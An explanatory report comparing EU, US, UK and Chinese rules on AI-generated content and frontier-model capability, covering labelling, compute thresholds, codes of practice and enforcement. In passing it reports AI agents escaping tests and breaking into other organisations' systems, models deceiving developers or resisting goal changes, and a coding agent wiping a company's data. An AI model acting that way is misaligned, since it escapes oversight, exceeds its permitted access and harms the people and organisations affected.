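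## How the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom and China divide their rules

Governments mostly deal with generated content through one set of rules and with growing capability through another, and they seldom weigh the two against each other. A legislature can ban deepfakes of candidates before an election, for example, without comparing deepfakes with AI-built weapons. A country's laws may be better evidence than a survey that it takes a risk seriously, since laws cost money to obey and enforce while an expert can answer a survey in a few minutes. But they seldom show which AI risks the country puts first.

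The table shows the main rules in early December 2026. It leaves out laws on intimate images, which do not fit neatly into either set.

| | What triggers a duty | Who bears it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, content | Offering a tool that generates content; publishing a deepfake or unreviewed text on public affairs | The tool's provider; the professional user | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
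| EU, capability | A model among the most capable, judged first by the computing used to train it | The model's provider | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| US, content | In many states, a deceptive deepfake of a candidate near an election | The person who spreads it, sometimes the platform | Varies by state |
| US, capability | In California, training a model above a computing threshold | The developer, with more duties for large companies | $1 million per violation in California |
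| UK, content | Illegal content, or content harmful to children, on an online service | The service | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |
| UK, capability | No dedicated law | Nobody | None |
| China, content | Generating or spreading synthetic content | The tool's provider, the platform and the user | Set by other laws |
| China, capability | A safety framework without legal force | Nobody | None |

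### Marks and labels in the EU

The European Union's AI Act covers both content and capability. Article 50 deals with generated content, and *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) lists its requirements. Providers of tools that produce synthetic text, images, audio or video must embed machine-readable markers. Companies and other professional users must clearly label any deepfake they publish. They must also label AI-generated text on matters of public interest unless someone has properly reviewed it, and a spelling check does not count as a review. Chatbot providers must make sure people know they are talking to a machine, unless it is obvious.

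Most of these duties began on 2 August 2026. Providers with tools already on the market had until 2 December to start marking the tools' output (Loyens & Loeff, *AI Act Transparency Obligations*, 2026).

If a travel agency publishes a realistic generated video of a real beach, the company that supplied the video tool must have put a marker in the file, and the agency must add a label telling viewers that the video is generated. A platform's software could find the marker even if the agency forgot the label.

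The Act does not prescribe a marking technique, but a voluntary code of practice does. According to the European Commission, companies that sign the code can use its measures to show that they comply, while others must prove to the authorities that their own methods are adequate. About 190 companies and organisations had signed by the end of July.

According to Orrick's *EU AI Act* (2026), the code's main requirement is two layers of marking for images, audio and video that people share online. One layer is digitally signed metadata, stored in the file, about its origin. The other is an imperceptible watermark in the picture or sound itself. Using both helps because they fail in different ways. For example, a screenshot loses the metadata but may keep the watermark.

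Text is harder to mark. Plain text in a chat window has no file to hold metadata, so the code requires only a watermark, and only for text of at least 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. It requires nothing for shorter text, which includes most social media posts, because no watermark yet works on it. The swarms of AI agents that Schroeder and colleagues fear could therefore use a tool that follows the code to pose as a town's residents for a year without any marker on their posts.

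MediaNews' *Od 2 grudnia starsze generatory AI też muszą znakować treści* (2026) reports that signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detection tools work together. The Commission's guidelines on Article 50, published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 November, are not binding, so the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on interpretation.

Article 50 does not apply to people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a consultant who publishes a fake recording of a candidate has to label it, but a student who makes one for fun does not. Satirical and artistic works need only a notice that does not spoil them. These exceptions are reasonable. The larger weakness is that labels depend on honesty. A fraudster who calls a woman using a clone of her son's voice won't tell her it is fake, and she can't run a detection tool while she is on the phone. Markers are more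 useful to platforms that scan uploads, and to investigators afterwards. Hamit also reports Google's warning that overlapping labels and legal notices could confuse people.

### The computing threshold

The AI Act's rules on capability apply to a model regardless of what it is used to produce. They place extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, the EU's term for a large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* puts a model in this class if it has "high impact capabilities". The Act presumes a model has them if its training took more than 10^25 (ten trillion trillion) floating-point operations, which are single calculations such as multiplying two numbers.

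A common approximation for the computing used in training is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. Doubling the parameters to 200 billion and using the same text raises the total to about 1.2 × 10^25, which is above it.

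This threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, and a model can't affect it by doing badly on a test. But it measures how much computing went into a model, not how dangerous it is. The experts who led drafting of the EU's code for these models assumed the rules would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass the threshold within a few years.

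The Commission can change the threshold, though the consolidated text of July 2026 still sets it at 10^25. A provider above the threshold can try to show that its model poses no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

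The Commission's power to designate models could be important for regulating persuasion, because Hackenburg and colleagues found that extra training can make even a small model much more persuasive. A campaign could use such a model that is well below the threshold, and the Act's duties on manipulation would not apply unless the Commission designated it.

### Four named risks, and how to add a fifth

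The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a different code from the one on marking. It is also voluntary, and its safety chapter gives providers of models with systemic risk one way to comply with the Act. Signatories must assess four risks for every such model:

- **Weapons:** the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents easier or more damaging.
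- **Loss of control:** people lose control of the model, for example because it deceives them, copies itself or resists changes to its goals.
- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example on power or water supplies.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model helps someone strategically distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

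Of the four risks, manipulation is the closest to content harm, but the code addresses a model's ability to persuade, deceive or target people, not any particular falsehood. For each of the four, a company must define risk tiers based on measurable capabilities, including at least one the model has not reached. The code allows other criteria only for other risks, and only if tiers are unsuitable. OpenAI's compliance document has no tiers for manipulation, which is hard to reconcile with the tier requirement.

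Companies also have to look for systemic risks beyond the four. They start with risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The code's examples include major accidents, threats to democratic processes, concentration of power, false content and child sexual abuse material. Companies then examine the nature and sources of each risk. To be systemic, a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale through the products and services built on the model. Other features, such as speed, irreversibility and a tendency to set off further harms, strengthen the case for treating a risk as systemic but are not essential.

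Sexual deepfakes would probably fail this test, even though the code lists them among its examples, because small apps can make them without an advanced model. Mass job loss is more likely to pass, because the examples include "economic security" and replacing office workers on a large scale may well require very capable models. But the examples do not mention unemployment, and the company that sells the model is the first to decide whether to count job loss as a risk.

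The requirement that a risk be specific to the most advanced capabilities becomes harder to meet as models improve, because the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the best existing models. Suppose only three models can run a convincing influence campaign this year, but 50 ordinary models can do so two years later. Read literally, the requirement might then exclude this risk, even though society would be in more danger from it. This is less of a problem for the four named risks, because signatories have to assess them anyway.

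### What the Commission has done since August

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, which it does through its AI Office. It can evaluate a model, restrict access to it, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* reports that the AI Office also enforces the content rules for tools whose provider supplies the underlying model and for tools built into very large platforms, while national authorities enforce them for most other tools.

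The AI Office sent its first requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 6 November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many times AI agents had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems, and which of these incidents had affected Europe. Henna Virkkunen of the Commission said the companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It had learned of some cases from the press, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

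Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. Some earlier headlines had called this an investigation.

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) asks whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a test. Some lawyers think the Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission will not apply the rules during testing, but that they do apply if a model gets out and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. An unreleased model carried out most of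 that attack, so if the lawyers are right, the Act would not cover most of the clearest example so far of the behaviour its loss-of-control rules address.

The Commission's argument is stronger if it focuses on what the company did before the escape. Bloomberg's sources say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, despite the Act's exemption for research. The code of practice, which both companies have signed, supports this argument because it requires them to manage risks during development as well as after release. But a voluntary code can't extend a law beyond its text, so a court might have to settle the matter.

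Deadlines for reporting incidents raise a similar problem. Under the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), a company has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. The time runs from when the company learns that its model was involved. If OpenAI learned this on 19 July, when it noticed the breach of its own network, it had until 24 July to report it. No deadline would have helped in the preceding week, when agents were breaking into systems without OpenAI's knowledge.

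### Deepfake laws in American courts

In the United States, most rules on both election deepfakes and frontier models come from the states. By the end of 2025, more than half had passed laws on political deepfakes. Texas passed the first in 2019, making it a crime to create and publish a deceptive deepfake video within 30 days of an election with intent to injure a candidate or influence the result. Other states allow such content if it carries a disclaimer.

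These laws must comply with the First Amendment, which protects political speech, including much false speech. In 2024, California passed one law requiring large platforms to remove or label deceptive election content and another restricting its distribution. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody campaign video using a clone of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the laws in court, as did X and others.

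A federal judge struck down both laws in August 2025. He found that the platform law conflicted with Section 230, a 1996 federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post. He also found that the distribution law violated the First Amendment because it restricted speech based on content when less restrictive remedies were available. In Minnesota, courts denied on procedural grounds Kohls's request to suspend a similar law, without deciding whether the law was constitutional.

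An American state could consider election deepfakes its gravest AI risk and still be unable to ban them. Older laws sometimes work better. Federal regulators fined the consultant behind the New Hampshire robocall under rules against falsifying caller ID, so they did not need a law on deepfakes. But a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in 2025.

### State laws on catastrophe and a federal promise

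Laws on frontier models mostly require developers to disclose information, so they restrict speech less directly. California's 2025 act, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The 200-billion-parameter model in the earlier example would fall under the EU's rules but not California's. Under SB 53, developers of covered models must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk if their annual revenue is above $500 million.

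California's definition of catastrophic risk covers harm with many victims only if the harm comes from a model that does one of three things: gives expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user. The second and third concern autonomy. Mass persuasion is not on the list, so a chatbot that persuaded a million people to refuse a vaccine would probably not count, even if many of them died.

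The act gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. But most kinds of incident count only if someone has been hurt or a catastrophic risk has materialised. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so it might have counted only under this exception, if at all. The EU's code covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is hurt.

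New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois lawmakers have addressed catastrophic risk in SB 315. The New York and California fines are small for the companies concerned. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, California's maximum fine of $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue, though the company could face a separate fine for each violation. The EU's maximum for the same company would be €15 million.

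The US federal government has preferred voluntary commitments to legal requirements. On 29 September 2026, Donald Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Trump described the accord as morally binding, but no court can enforce it. ITWeb reports that he also rejected "overly burdensome regulation" and ordered federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

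An accord can still help, because an outside auditor may find a problem that a company has missed, and investors may question a company that breaks a public promise. But a company could leave the accord when it becomes inconvenient. When California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI, he said that developers have a legal responsibility to prevent their models from carrying out cyberattacks during testing as well as after release. If the courts agree, ordinary state law could apply to a model's escape from a test even where the rules on frontier models do not.

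### Britain's change of name

The United Kingdom set up its AI Safety Institute in 2023 to test advanced models. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and said it would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, or enable fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

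The change was only partly a move from content to capability, because the institute dropped its focus on bias but still studied two of the gravest content harms. The government announced a new team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, including the use of AI to make images of child sexual abuse. Institute staff also continued to study persuasion, and were among the researchers who found in 2026 that AI could out-persuade debate champions. The institute can publish worrying results like these, but it has no legal power to stop a company from releasing the model.

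Britain's binding rules concern online content. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content and protect children, whether a person or an AI system made the content. If an anonymous account publishes a forged recording of a minister, Ofcom does not need to establish which tool made it. Whether the recording is illegal matters more, for instance because a foreign state is using it to interfere in British politics. Many political falsehoods are legal, so the Act may not require platforms to deal with a convincing fake made by a domestic activist.

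The UK government's priorities look quite different from its laws. In September 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, said he was most focused on cybersecurity, according to *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’* (Ahmed, 2026). He was also concerned about models that go beyond their instructions and about biochemical risks, which the spread of AI tools could raise. He thought an existential threat would require a series of quite demanding logical steps. Narayan called testing "good but clearly insufficient", yet the AI update the government published that month listed no bill on frontier models. A week after the update, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a comprehensive AI bill.

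Britain's statutes suggest that it cares mainly about content, but the minister's interview suggests that cyberattacks come first. Both impressions are partly right, because Parliament spent years on the Online Safety Act before advanced chatbots became popular, while ministers have dealt with capability by funding tests and negotiating with companies.

### China's labels, companions and safety framework

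China has the most detailed rules on labelling. Since 1 September 2025, providers of AI tools there have had to add visible or audible labels to many kinds of synthetic content and embed hidden information about its origin in the file. Users who post such content must declare it. Platforms must check files for the hidden information and tell viewers if they find it. If the information is missing and the user has declared nothing, a platform that detects other signs of AI must label the content as suspected synthetic content.

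In the EU, by contrast, the professional user adds the visible label, and Article 50 gives platforms no general duty to look for markers. The Chinese system works better when uploaders lie, because it does not rely on them alone. But it also makes platforms guess, and a cautious one might label a genuine protest video as suspected AI content. That would help anyone who wanted to dismiss the video as fake, an effect known as the liar's dividend. China's labelling measures set no fines of their own and leave penalties to existing laws.

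In July 2026 China added rules on human-like AI services, such as companion chatbots. The regulators' December 2025 draft would have required providers to watch for signs of emotional dependence, remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and have a person take over the conversation if a user threatened suicide. Shortly before the final rules took effect on 15 July, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable human-like custom agents.

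AI companions do not fit well under content or capability. A companion might never say anything false or illegal, and it doesn't need an especially capable model. The possible harm comes from a relationship that lasts for months, so labelling each message would do little to prevent it. If millions of people came to depend on companions, that would also be a kind of social disruption.

China deals with loss of control mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee and other bodies updated in September 2025. The framework does not rule out future systems acquiring outside resources, copying themselves and competing with people for control. It calls for safeguards that keep people in charge. The scenario it describes resembles the loss-of-control risk in the EU's code, but the framework is guidance and creates no offence or fine.

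China's government controlled online speech long before generative AI, and it already had the agencies, filing systems and platform duties it needed for labelling. Its labelling rules are therefore not evidence that its leaders take loss of control less seriously than unlabelled videos. China's 2023 rules for generative AI also require content to reflect "core socialist values", so some of its content rules protect the state from criticism as well as people from deception.

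### Why lawmakers choose one route or the other

Lawmakers can hear from victims of harmful AI-generated content and examine the evidence, which they cannot do for a pandemic that has not happened. A councillor, for example, can play a committee the fake recording that ended her campaign. Countries also have laws on fraud, harassment, defamation and elections, so legislators can often extend one of them instead of designing a new system. However, content rules have to reach anyone with a phone, including people abroad who intend to ignore them.

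Capability rules apply to far fewer parties than content rules do. If the EU's capability rules cover 15 companies, an official could in principle know the safety staff at all of them. The rules can also take effect before anyone is hurt, which is essential when the harm cannot be undone. And a regulator can enforce a limit on computing power without deciding whether a political joke is deceptive.

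Officials who regulate capability depend heavily on what the companies tell them. Under the EU's code, the provider identifies the risks, defines the risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, though outside evaluators usually test the model too. The experts who led the drafting wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and worried that nobody there was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. The Commission learned of some incidents from newspapers, which suggests that their concerns were justified.

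A rule about a particular kind of content can also depend on what a tool can do and how its maker has restrained it. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that the EU's new ban on undressing tools applies to a general-purpose image generator if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce the forbidden images without much technical work and lacks adequate safeguards. A similar rule for cloned voices could require providers to check that a speaker had consented. This would do more against fraud than requiring a label, because a fraudster would leave the label out.

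### Autonomy and jobs between the rules

None of the main duties in the four jurisdictions applies simply because a system acts without supervision. The EU's code treats autonomy as a possible source of systemic risk, but only for models the Act already covers. California's rules count crimes a system commits without supervision only if they could cause a catastrophe. The coding agent that wiped PocketOS's data caused far less harm than that. The EU's code would require a report of the incident only if the model behind the agent posed systemic risk and the loss counted as serious harm to property.

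One of the AI Act's content rules also applies to agents. According to Orrick, under the Commission's guidelines providers must design agents that are likely to deal with people to disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. An agent that phones a restaurant to book a table, for example, should tell the restaurant both facts. This makes it easier to establish who is responsible for a bad booking, but it does not limit what the agent may do. The Act's more direct requirements for human oversight apply to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The EU has postponed those requirements until December 2027, and they start in August 2028 for high-risk systems built into regulated products.

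Job loss fits the existing rules even less well. The high-risk rules will cover AI that helps decide whom to hire or dismiss, but not an employer's decision to use AI instead of hiring someone. Since 2025, New York has asked employers that report mass layoffs to say whether automation contributed, but a firm does not have to give notice when it recruits fewer trainees.

AI law may not be the best place to deal with unemployment, since governments can respond through taxes, training, benefits and labour law, whatever caused the job losses. A country could therefore consider job loss its most serious AI problem and spend billions on it without ever passing an AI law. To a lesser extent, existing law also covers autonomy, because a company that deploys a badly supervised agent may already be liable under a contract or for negligence.

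### What a count of laws would measure

The number of laws on a risk does not measure how well people are protected from it. More American states have laws on election deepfakes than on catastrophic risk, but many of the deepfake laws are variations on the same idea. The EU's AI Act is one regulation that applies in 27 countries, and 27 national copies of it would give no more protection. Counting laws also gives a law that a court has struck down the same weight as one that companies obey.

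A country may have no new law on an AI risk because its old laws are adequate. Killing people with a pathogen was illegal long before AI, so a country does not need a separate offence for doing so with a chatbot's help. It may still need a rule for developers, because punishing the murderer comes too late to save the victims. Sexual deepfakes have led to many new laws, partly because older laws often covered only real photographs.

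Fines don't provide a reliable ranking either. Under the AI Act, the maximum is 3% of turnover or €15 million, both for a company that fails to mark generated images and for one that fails to manage the risk of losing control of its model. For supplying a banned undressing tool, the maximum is 7% or €35 million. The higher fine is probably due to the ban rather than a judgment that undressing tools are more than twice as serious as loss of control. The EU permits the development of powerful models under conditions, and laws often punish breaking a ban more heavily than mishandling a permitted activity.

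Budgets and staff numbers might reveal more about a government's priorities, since they show what it will pay for after a law passes. But a regulator that supervises thousands of online services needs more people than one that examines 15 companies, even if the 15 companies pose the greater danger.
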